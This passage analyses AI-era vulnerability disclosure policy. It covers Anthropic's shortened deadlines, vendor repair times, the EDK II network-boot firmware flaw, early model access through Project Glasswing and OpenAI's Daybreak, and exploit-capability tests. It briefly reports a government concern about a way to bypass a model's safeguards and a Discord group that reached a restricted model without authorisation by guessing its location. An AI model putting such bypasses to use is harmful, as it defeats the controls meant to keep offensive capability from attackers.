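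Anthropic's own ledger doesn't show how often other people find the same flaws, because its "duplicate" label covers flaws that Anthropic itself entered twice. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck took the rise in duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the rise doesn't show whether they were.

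Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in the ledger that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with these, because the deadline only starts when Anthropic reports a flaw. If others rediscover flaws as often as Anthropic believes, the months that a finding can wait in its queue are also dangerous. Anthropic's policy sets no limit on this wait beyond the aim of notifying maintainers "as soon as possible".

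Secrecy can also fail when outsiders get only a rough idea of what a flaw involves. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from such a hint. He could have been exploiting it well before the public patch. A three-month embargo during which a few hints leak may no longer be good enough.

### How many flaws vendors can repair in 30 days

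The calculation leaves out the possibility that the second finder is honest and sends Ines another report, as Samba's second finders did. It also doesn't account for some flaws being much easier to find than others. If a model finds the easy ones within a week, a 30-day deadline is too late for those, and the hard ones might have stayed secret for 90 days anyway.

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out whether vendors have repaired a flaw before it is published. Publication lets every attacker read about a flaw that they might never have learned of otherwise. In another invented case, vendors would normally repair 40 of 100 flaws between day 30 and day 90. If they don't speed up, a 30-day deadline means all 40 are published before a patch exists. With a 90-day deadline and the high rate of 1% a day, other people would find at most 18 of the 40 during those 60 days, and some of those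 people would be honest. So the shorter deadline exposes fewer flaws only if it leads vendors to repair at least 23 of the 40 by day 30.

This comparison counts flaws but not how long each goes unrepaired. It also leaves out the protection owners gain by unplugging a device after reading about its flaw. But it shows why the speed of repair matters at least as much as the rate of rediscovery.

Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, and more than half of the fixes would have missed even a 90-day deadline. In the most recent quarter the median was 148 days, though that covers only six weeks and 28 flaws.

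The figures may partly reflect the deadline. The median stayed just under 120 days for a decade, which suggests that large vendors take roughly the time they are given. If so, a shorter deadline would speed them up.

Chrome is much faster, taking a median of 44 days to handle reports from outsiders in 2025 and 36 to 45 in 2026, though the typical report would still miss Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took a median of 16 to 26 days. Google may have given those reports priority, or the flaws may have been more serious or easier to fix. A company with Google's resources can evidently meet a 30-day deadline for many flaws, but that is weak evidence that Ines could.

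GNOME's experience is closer to hers. Its maintainers typically fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all, and very few used the rest of the 90 days. For such a project, the last two months of secrecy achieve almost nothing. They may even do harm, because other contributors sometimes fix a flaw once they can see it.

The maintainer Sebastian Pipping hoped that other projects wouldn't copy GNOME. He objected that several reports can arrive at nearly the same time, and that GNOME's record doesn't show what would work elsewhere. Coopersmith (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that GNOME's point was that flaws still open on day 30 mostly stayed open until day 90, not that most flaws were fixed within 30 days. Both are right, because GNOME has good evidence for its own rule, but a project that regularly finishes its repairs in the second month would have flaws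 published before it fixed them under the same rule.

### The case against the cut and Anthropic's replies

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main worry was that a sudden cut in the time before publication would reveal unrepaired flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their procedures. They also warned that a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline may stop trying.

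Project Zero accepted these points, so it will take more than a year to cut the period to 30 days. Anthropic gave maintainers only 46 days' notice and will adopt a 30-day period for serious flaws a full year before Project Zero does. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement why a gradual change wouldn't work.

Anthropic accepts that shorter periods may put more pressure on maintainers, but points to help it already offered: attached patches, an agreed pace for large batches and free scans. Maintainers can also apply for six months of free access to Claude and for looser safeguards on defensive work.

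An attached patch should let Ines repair a small flaw like the one in Larch well within 30 days, but 1Password's tests suggest that such patches would often fail for complicated flaws. The agreement on pace may help a busy project more than the patch does, because ten reports spread over ten weeks are easier to handle than ten with the same deadline. Extra scans help Ines find flaws earlier but also give her more to repair.

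Anthropic will also agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that engineers can repair only by changing a technical standard. These exceptions are sensible and cover many of the cases in which 30 days would be impossible. Anthropic gives no test for what counts as hard to update, so a digital picture frame might also qualify.

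The new periods also don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company didn't state which deadline those findings follow. This exception could be very large. Most of Anthropic's reports so far have skipped the outside firms' check, and the company hasn't published how many of those its own staff reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how many similar reports the 30-day and 45-day deadlines will cover.

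### Deadlines that Anthropic missed

Anthropic didn't keep to its 90 days either. It disclosed in the November announcement that it hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws within that limit. It was giving their maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports on its dashboard. The deadline for notices sent on the day of the announcement would be 16 December 2026.

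People outside Anthropic had expected the problem. On 9 June Garrity found ten entries in the disclosure ledger that were more than 90 days old and still hidden, and 168 more that would reach that age within 30 days. He called the next month "the real test". Anthropic then didn't update the ledger until late summer, so it can't have used the ledger to reveal any of the 168 on time.

Vendors may have received extensions for some of those flaws, and others may have turned out to be duplicates. Garrity also found that the ledger's publication dates don't match the days entries appeared, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. Outsiders therefore can't use those dates to check whether Anthropic published on time.

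Anthropic hasn't published the number of overdue flaws, but it may be in the hundreds. The company had sent 1,596 reports by June, and all of them were more than 90 days old by November. At that point, Anthropic knew of 629 patches across all the reports it had ever sent. Duplicates and withdrawn findings account for some of the difference, and the admission concerns only serious flaws.

Anthropic also didn't explain the delay. It may have been reluctant to publish flaws that volunteers hadn't repaired, which would be humane and quite possibly right for users. But that would also mean the company found a 90-day deadline too strict in practice shortly before it adopted a 30-day one. Zorz similarly notes that these flaws remained unrepaired after a deadline three times as long as the new one.

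A threat to publish works only if vendors believe it. Vendors believed Project Zero because it published on time even when Microsoft objected, but those that followed Anthropic's ledger in 2026 had less reason to hurry. The first serious flaws under the new rules reach their publication deadline on 31 January 2027.

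## A flaw that many manufacturers had to fix

A deadline works best when one company writes the code, ships it and updates it, as Google does with Chrome. Setting one for Larch is harder, because Ines's patch reaches owners only through Northgate, which may be one of thirty companies that sell products containing Larch. Suppose Ines needs 10 days to write the patch, the companies need 60 to test and release their updates, and most owners install them within another 30. If each step starts only when the previous one ends, most owners have the patch by day 100. If the finder publishes on day 30, Ines has been finished for 20 days, but the companies are only a third of the way through their work.

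An embargo can shorten this. The thirty companies hear about the flaw when Ines does, prepare their updates in private and say nothing until a set date. But a leak from any one of them can end the secrecy. If each company independently had a 2% chance of leaking the flaw (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among *n* companies would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% with five companies and 45% with thirty.

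Telling fewer companies lowers that risk but leaves the others unprepared. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, recalls that in 2014 a few firms learned in advance of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and used their head start as advertising, while the makers of Linux distributions had no time to prepare. The embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre lasted about six months and collapsed six days early. Parties to an embargo often label what they share under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels range from "red", for named recipients only, to "clear", for anyone. The labels have no legal force and work only while everyone respects them.

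### The flaw in EDK II

In 2026 an embargo on a flaw in EDK II broke. EDK II is open-source code for UEFI firmware, which starts a computer before the operating system loads, and most hardware makers base their own firmware on it. The TianoCore project maintains EDK II, and Microsoft maintains a separate version called Project Mu. Suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix build their own firmware on EDK II, and manufacturers put that firmware into their machines. A fix may therefore have to pass through two or three companies before it reaches a server's owner.

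The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is a memory error in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over the network. Companies use this feature to set up servers in bulk. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker needs no password but must reach the machine during the short time it is starting up this way. The attacker can then reliably crash the machine, or take control of it if they also know which firmware build it runs. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, the check that should have prevented this, was switched on.

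TianoCore rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. The rating fits the damage an attacker could do, since the attack comes before any of the operating system's defences are running. It is a weaker guide to how many servers an attacker could reach. A server that never starts over the network isn't exposed in this way, and Claessens (2026), in *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, reported that nobody knew how many machines were exposed.

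The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Developers carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, in November 2010, so early reports called the flaw 16 years old. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times since 2008, and auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it, but no one had noticed the error.

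### From May to November 2026

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May using a review system built on Google's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the results, the system cross-checks suspected flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. In early September an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools.

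The public was supposed to hear about the flaw in January 2027. But AMI, one of the suppliers, published the fix as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that anyone can read. Kershaw counts this as a broken embargo. The rest of the year's events look different from the position of someone who owns a server:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the owner could do about it |
|---|---|---|
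| May | Google's team found the flaw | Nothing |
| Early September | Anthropic's model found it too | Nothing |
| 15 October | TianoCore accepted the fix into EDK II | Very little, without an advisory or new firmware |
| 22 October | TianoCore published its advisory | Turn off network booting or restrict the network it uses |
| 11–13 November | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) dated its fixed firmware | Install it, on the HPE models that had it |
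| Late November | Google and Anthropic published their accounts | Understand the flaw in detail |

The HPE dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Google may not have told TianoCore about the flaw in the same month it found it, so the table doesn't show how long TianoCore took to respond. AMI evidently had a fix before the flaw became public, so at least one supplier learned of the flaw during the embargo.

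AMI may not have acted in bad faith when it opened the pull request. Developers on an open-source project normally post a change in public to get it reviewed. AMI builds its firmware on EDK II and also offered the project this fix, so it had to keep the fix secret under the embargo while publishing it for review. Embargoes on open-source code have this weakness in general, because publishing a fix reveals the flaw. To keep the embargo until January, every supplier would have had to build and test its firmware with a change that was missing from the public code.

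Server owners were probably worst off between 15 and 22 October, when they had no advisory to act on but anyone who followed changes to EDK II could work out the flaw from the fix, which capable models now do quickly. TianoCore then published at least ten weeks before the planned date, which was better than waiting once the fix was public. Companies with many servers employ people who can do more than install an update, so Microsoft's old argument for private notice, that most customers can protect themselves only that way, applies less to them. In January 2024, researchers disclosed PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in the same part of EDK II, and CERT/CC advised turning off network booting where nobody used it and isolating the network where somebody did. Both precautions also help against the 2026 flaw, and neither needs new firmware.

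The early disclosure doesn't seem to have led to attacks so far. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks as of 2 December, 41 days after the advisory, although it mentions three public collections of exploit code. This is only mildly reassuring, since malicious code in firmware runs beneath most security tools and can survive an operating system reinstall, so a victim might not know yet.

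Google's firmware team had also kept the flaw secret for longer than Project Zero, another Google team, normally would. Even if the firmware team found it on the last day of May, 144 days passed before the advisory. The EDK II embargo leaked, as Project Zero says embargoes among several parties do. It is harder to say whether the embargo also slowed the repair, because developers deliberately keep a finished fix out of the public code until an embargo ends. The months before 15 October therefore don't measure how long anyone needed to write the fix. The title of Google's account, which calls the flaw "PXEcute", refers to "the new reality of firmware embargoes".

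### Code that nobody looked after

The faulty driver belongs to NetworkPkg, a package that has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, half a year before the PixieFail flaws came out. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its packages without a maintainer, but the position was still vacant when Google found the flaw in May.

A disclosure policy depends on a designated maintainer to do several jobs. Ines knows why each line of Larch is there, so she can tell whether a report is right and whether a patch would break something else. She can also agree on a date with the finder. If she had left in 2023, a report might still reach someone connected with Larch, but that person would have to learn the code first and would probably have other work. Anthropic's rule of contacting an outside coordinator when nobody answers wouldn't help much either. TianoCore had people to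 write to, but nobody whose job was to repair the package.

Anthropic supplied much of the missing work. Besides the report, its model produced a fix, unit tests (small programs that check the corrected code), backports and detection rules, and Anthropic's researchers verified the work before the fix went to the maintainers. The tests matter more than usual here because a reviewer who doesn't know the package can run them instead of relying on the finder's explanation. Backports are versions of the fix for older releases of EDK II. Firmware suppliers often keep an old release for years, and without a backport each would have to adapt the fix itself. Detection rules let a company spot an attempted attack on a server that has no update yet.

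Correcting a length calculation is much easier than making the repairs in 1Password's tests, and similar to adding the missing check in Larch. But Anthropic helped only with the public code. Suppliers change EDK II for their own products, and only they and the manufacturers can check whether the fix works in a particular server.

### From corrected code to a corrected server

Manufacturers release firmware updates separately for each model of machine, and Anthropic expects this one to take months to reach the servers in use. HPE was fairly quick, with its first fixed builds dated 20 days after the advisory and 27 days after TianoCore accepted the fix, although it may have started work earlier under the embargo.

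An owner can't easily tell whether a server has the flaw. According to EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026), TianoCore said the flaw affects the development version of EDK II as it stood on 14 September. That is useful to AMI's engineers, but a server's owner sees only the manufacturer's version number, which usually doesn't show which EDK II code is inside, and has to wait for the manufacturer to say whether the server is affected.

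Manufacturers and suppliers sometimes need weeks to answer that question. Sarvepalli, who writes notices about such flaws for CERT/CC, records that CERT/CC told the manufacturer Gigabyte about a different firmware flaw on 17 March 2026. Gigabyte's statement is dated 11 May, 55 days later. In another case that spring, CERT/CC notified AMI on 8 April and AMI replied the next day, according to Sarvepalli. Insyde wrote in the same case, in a reply that CERT/CC reproduces, that it believed most of its customers were safe because they had left out the flawed component, but that a few had included it for their own reasons. A supplier in that position can't say whether a product is vulnerable without knowing what the manufacturer did with the supplier's code. After PixieFail, SecurityWeek reported that CERT/CC had confirmed four affected suppliers and didn't know whether many others were affected.

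Sometimes a fix never reaches the devices that need it. In 2025 the security firm Binarly found a flaw in devices on the market that AMI said it had already "identified, resolved, and pointed out under confidentiality in 2018", as heise's *AMI Aptio BIOS* reports. AMI rated the flaw's severity at 5.8 out of 10, and Binarly rated it at 8.2. That July, CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025) described more flaws that AMI said it had dealt with earlier and that had reappeared in Gigabyte's products. TechSpot's *Firmware flaws in over 200 Gigabyte motherboards could lead to undetectable malware* explains that AMI had sent out fixes confidentially but Gigabyte had often failed to build them in properly.

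Confidentiality seems to have made these failures harder to catch. If AMI tells its customers about a flaw privately and nobody publishes it, the owner of a Gigabyte computer doesn't know to ask for the update, and other researchers can't check whether Gigabyte installed it. An embargo gives manufacturers time to prepare, but unless it ends with a public notice, a manufacturer can skip the work without anyone noticing. CVE-2026-97631 at least has a public identifier that computer owners can look up. Even so, HD Moore, a security researcher whom Kershaw cites, expects it to be a "forever" bug that remains in machines their makers no longer support.

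### One date for the code and the products

The January date suited the manufacturers but was far later than the fix to the code itself required, and no single date would have suited both. If Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws had applied, and Anthropic had reported the flaw by 10 September, the deadline would have passed by 10 October, before TianoCore had accepted the fix and a month before HPE's first fixed builds. Anthropic allows separate schedules for software that is hard to update, which surely includes server firmware, but it would still have to negotiate a date with many parties.

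A second deadline, counted from the patch, handles the problem better, but how well depends on whose patch starts the count. Anthropic published its account on 30 November, 46 days after TianoCore accepted the fix, in line with the 45-day wait in its old rules. Under the new 30-day wait, the full details could have appeared on 14 November, one day after the date of HPE's last listed builds and before most owners could have installed an update. If the wait began only when manufacturers had updates ready, the slowest of them could delay publication indefinitely. Publishing a short notice with advice on precautions when the code changes, and the technical account some months later, would protect owners better than either starting point, though a skilled attacker could still read the fix.

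The flaw went unreported for 18 years, and then Anthropic rediscovered it three to four months after Google found it. At the old rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of a repeat within four months is about 2%. But this case may make rediscovery look more common than it is, because a flaw found by two well-known companies attracts attention, while nobody publishes a list of the flaws that Google's system found in May and no one else has found since. The two companies also had the same reason to search NetworkPkg, which had produced nine flaws in 2024 and had no maintainer. Two models searching randomly chosen code might rarely find the same flaw.

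The timing also supports a 30-day deadline less than it might seem. A 90-day period starting on 31 May would have ended on 29 August, shortly before Anthropic's model found the flaw. The case counts against keeping a flaw secret from May until January, because Anthropic also knew about it by September. Anthropic sent the maintainers a fix, but neither it nor Google could have known whether an attacker had also found the flaw by September.

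## Giving vendors the model before its release

A report like the one on EDK II warns maintainers about one mistake in one program. A red team may also learn something that such reports don't cover, for example that a new model lets people with no security training find a serious flaw overnight. If Anthropic tells Northgate that Larch mishandles certain photographs, Northgate can install Ines's patch and move on. If Anthropic instead warns that such a model exists and that rivals will soon have one too, Northgate has no patch to install, so it has to search the rest of its software, speed up its updates, and perhaps stop selling frames it can't update.

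Vendors can act on this second kind of warning much better if they get the model along with it. By 9 June 2026 Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published a week earlier, says that about 50 organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The announcement doesn't explain how they checked and rated these flaws, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. But one would expect a large difference, because 50 organisations can check their own findings at the same time, while Anthropic's reports all have to pass through Anthropic.

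Early access also covers code that Anthropic can't search. Suppose Northgate wrote its own program for updating the frames and keeps the source code secret. Anthropic's red team would need authorisation to test that program, and the model would then have to reconstruct the source code. With early access, Northgate's engineers can give the model the source code and explain what the program must never do. Claude Mythos 5 found logic bugs far more often when researchers told it this kind of rule. Because nobody outside Northgate knows about the flaw, the company can repair it without a disclosure deadline, but outsiders also can't check that it did.

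### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release it to the public. Cheng and colleagues say one of the main reasons was the model's ability to build complete exploits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside organisations that got the model. Four were large software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), and three made chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco). The others were the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them in the announcement.

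Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000, so the full sum would pay for at least 5,000 such searches at that price. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups: $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest to two security projects through the Linux Foundation. It committed 25 times as much in credits for running the model as it gave to groups that help volunteers deal with the results. This somewhat overstates the gap, since partners can also use the credits to write patches, and a dollar of credit presumably costs Anthropic less than a dollar in cash. But by June Anthropic itself was describing checking, disclosing and patching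 flaws as the bottleneck.

The published conditions were loose. Partners would use the model for defence, which included searching their own systems and open-source code, testing finished programs without their source code, and trying to break into their own networks. They would share information with one another "to the extent they're able", which lets each partner decide how much to share. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

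On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

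### When the large vendors first heard

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a post defending the company's record that it had the model, Mythos, by February. That date fits a Bloomberg account quoted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, in which Nicholas Carlini, who tests Anthropic's models for dangerous uses, tried Mythos one February evening between events at a wedding in Bali and was staggered by the results.

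When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Some vendors must therefore have had it in March or earlier. Anthropic didn't say which ones, so this doesn't establish when Microsoft, Google or Apple first heard.

Vendors that Anthropic hadn't contacted probably got their first warning about the model from the press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recalls that Fortune revealed its existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft announcement public. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and several other security companies then fell by between 5% and 11%.

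Anthropic has also confirmed that it told senior US officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses "prior to any external release", according to a spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that, according to Anthropic, the briefings included CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. The article discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Officials were briefed by March if "external release" includes giving the model to partners, but they may have been briefed only a few days before the public announcement if the phrase refers to that alone.

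Two anonymous sources told CNBC that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about AI security roughly a week before the launch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic declined to comment on the call but confirmed a meeting with senior officials. Anonymous sources also told Bloomberg that several large banks besides JPMorganChase had the model, and that the government had asked them to use it to search for flaws.

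The call may well have happened, but it is weak evidence of when vendors were first warned. If Google and Microsoft were among the partners that had used the model for weeks, their security teams knew about it before their chief executives joined the call.

### From confidential findings to three tiers

Quartz reports that Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. The partners had reportedly asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers learned that they had the model. Those fears were reasonable, but the rule could have left people like Ines uninformed. If JPMorganChase had found the flaw in Larch, a strict reading of the rule would have allowed it to repair its own copy and tell Anthropic, but not to warn Ines or Northgate directly. The rule can't have been that strict for everyone, since Mozilla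 publicly described its results with the model in April.

In May, Anthropic loosened its terms for sharing Mythos findings. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now share them with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, maintainers, the media and the public. Partners still have to follow the norms of coordinated disclosure.

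Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* links the change to criticism that the old terms left smaller organisations exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". His letter probably didn't cause the change by itself, because critics had already been pressing the company for some time, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had started sending partners the new terms the week before he wrote.

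The new terms let partners share at their own discretion. JPMorganChase could now tell Ines about the flaw in Larch, but it could also repair its own copy and say nothing.

Access widened further over the summer. Amodei says Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse. In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), the company gave more defenders access to the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

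| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

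Ines could apply for Defense Access on a paid plan if she proved her identity. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. They may use the programme for their own code and for independent coordinated disclosure, but need separate approval to do security work for customers. Anthropic doesn't list any duty to tell others about flaws that members find.

Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions, without having to apply again. The US government, which had to be briefed about Mythos in the spring, now reviews every new applicant for that tier together with Anthropic.

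The merger also changed what members receive. In April, Glasswing partners had a model that the public couldn't use. In October, members mainly gained looser safeguards, either on models that anyone could use or on Mythos, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable. The looser safeguards let Northgate do more security work, but Anthropic doesn't promise members access to new models before the public gets them.

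### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* dates it to February 2026 and describes OpenAI's plan to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, a much wider group than Anthropic's first 50 or so organisations.

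OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (16 April 2026) lists 17 participating companies, eight of them banks or investment firms. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were also in Glasswing's first group. Apple, Google and Microsoft aren't on the list, although flaws in their products would affect far more people than flaws in a bank's private code. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, and Trail of Bits was among the first recipients. It also gave CAISI and the UK's AISI a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to test.

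OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. It added two tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Under Daybreak Blue, several of OpenAI's general models refuse fewer defensive requests. Daybreak Red adds models that specialise in cybersecurity and allows exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations in Red need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI warns that a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access. It offers to subsidise critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

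Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's own disclosure policy is less strict, because it covers other companies' commercial software without requiring permission. Northgate could presumably search the copy of Larch in its frames, but it couldn't use Daybreak to search a competitor's product for flaws without permission.

In its April announcement, OpenAI said it wanted participants to share what they discovered, but its published terms for Daybreak don't require them to. OpenAI does consider whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which may favour those that share.

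### The case for choosing a few vendors, and who loses by it

Giving a dangerous new model first to the makers of widely used software lets a few organisations protect many people. If the developer released it to everyone at once, criminals would get it on the same day as vendors. Giving it to nobody would leave the software's flaws in place when a less careful company built a similar model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. Repairs to Windows or Linux also protect companies that Anthropic never invited, including Northgate if it uses either.

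These repairs don't help with Northgate's own code. The Next Web notes that critics objected to a few dozen organisations getting the model before everyone else, and that the May terms didn't change this. Partners could pass on findings, but outsiders still couldn't run their own searches. Quartz reports that US banks with access shared findings with smaller banks, which helps only where the banks use the same software.

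Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. Its programme then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic couldn't have checked hundreds of thousands of applicants in eight weeks, but it could have published its admission criteria from the start, so that excluded vendors knew which ones they didn't meet.

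Vendors in some countries are at a particular disadvantage. Amodei says turning away companies under Chinese control cost Anthropic money. When assessing applicants, Anthropic now considers whether someone could divert the model or a government could compel access to it. These checks are sensible for a tool that writes exploits, but people in excluded countries also use vulnerable software, and their vendors have to wait for public models or for someone else's report.

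Even organisations in allied countries depend on the US government for access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to shut off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, but it showed that vendors could lose a model while searching for vulnerabilities, through no fault of their own.

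In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI had supplied much of the best outside evidence on earlier models, so its exclusion also affects vendors that want to know how seriously to take a warning.

Early access also gives members a commercial advantage because they can secure their products before their rivals can, an objection made in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, compete with several security companies that weren't among the named partners. According to the same critique, exchanging information in a private group could weaken competition, and shutting others out might count as an illegal joint refusal to deal. The refusal argument seems weaker, since Anthropic chose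 the members and a joint refusal would require an agreement among companies.

Anthropic also gained from the arrangement, because partners that built their security work around Mythos were likely to become paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the promotion of the model as "fear-based marketing". Altman sells a competing product, and outside tests support much of what Anthropic said about Mythos. Amodei argues that Anthropic gave up much of a lead of several months by holding the model back. Anthropic could have lost sales in the short term and still won customers and a reputation for caution.

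### Access by people whom nobody had approved

A handful of people in a private Discord chat were using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location, partly from what earlier leaks had revealed about Anthropic's habits, and was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

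The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access is well documented. Their motives are less certain, though they described themselves as curious, and Bloomberg reported that they hadn't used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had found no sign that its own core systems were affected.

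David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, called a leak inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a good general argument against large groups, but a smaller group of partners might not have prevented this leak, which reportedly came through a company working for Anthropic, not through Apple or Microsoft. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model is speculation, although a state intelligence service would certainly have had more resources than a Discord group.

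The incident shows that Anthropic couldn't reliably limit the model to defenders even on the first day. It may have prompted some of the controls in the October tiers, which include caps on users, background checks for the two higher tiers, and access keys that are either short-lived or not issued at all. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect such checks to prevent all misuse.

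### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's ability within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports AISI's results from the end of April, about three weeks after Glasswing began. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, a difference that means almost nothing with so few attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested later succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second network that no model had finished before. Mythos also did better in the exploit tests published in May, so GPT-5.5 was close but probably not equal.

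OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.5 and filtered requests for exploits, so the absence of a catastrophe after its launch gives vendors little evidence of what attackers would do with an unrestricted model. Epoch AI notes that some people took that absence as a sign that fears about Mythos were exaggerated.

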